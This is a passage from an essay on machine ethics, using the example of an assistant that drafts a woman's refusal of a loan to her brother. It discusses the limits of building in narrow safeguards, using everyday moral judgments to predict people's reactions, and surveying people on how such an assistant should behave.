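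Talat and colleagues would give machines a smaller role. A seat belt protects people without understanding ethics, and they think developers can likewise build in specific safeguards while humans make the moral decisions and take responsibility for them. This works well for narrow tools but is harder to apply to an assistant that writes to a user's family, because even its choice of words can affect whether the brother feels humiliated.

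Under either approach, everyday judgments remain useful for predicting how people will react. An assistant that knows how people usually react to a refused loan can warn the woman that a blunt message may end the relationship. This prediction relies only on the first two claims, and doesn't assume that the judgments are correct or that the assistant should live by them.

Researchers can ask people directly how the assistant itself should behave. They could show respondents the woman's request and ask whether it would be acceptable for the assistant to draft the refusal as asked, add a warning about the eviction, or urge her to reconsider. They could put the question to people in the brother's position as well as hers. Few respondents will have thought much about what an assistant owes the recipient of a message it drafts, so their answers may change as they gain experience with assistants.
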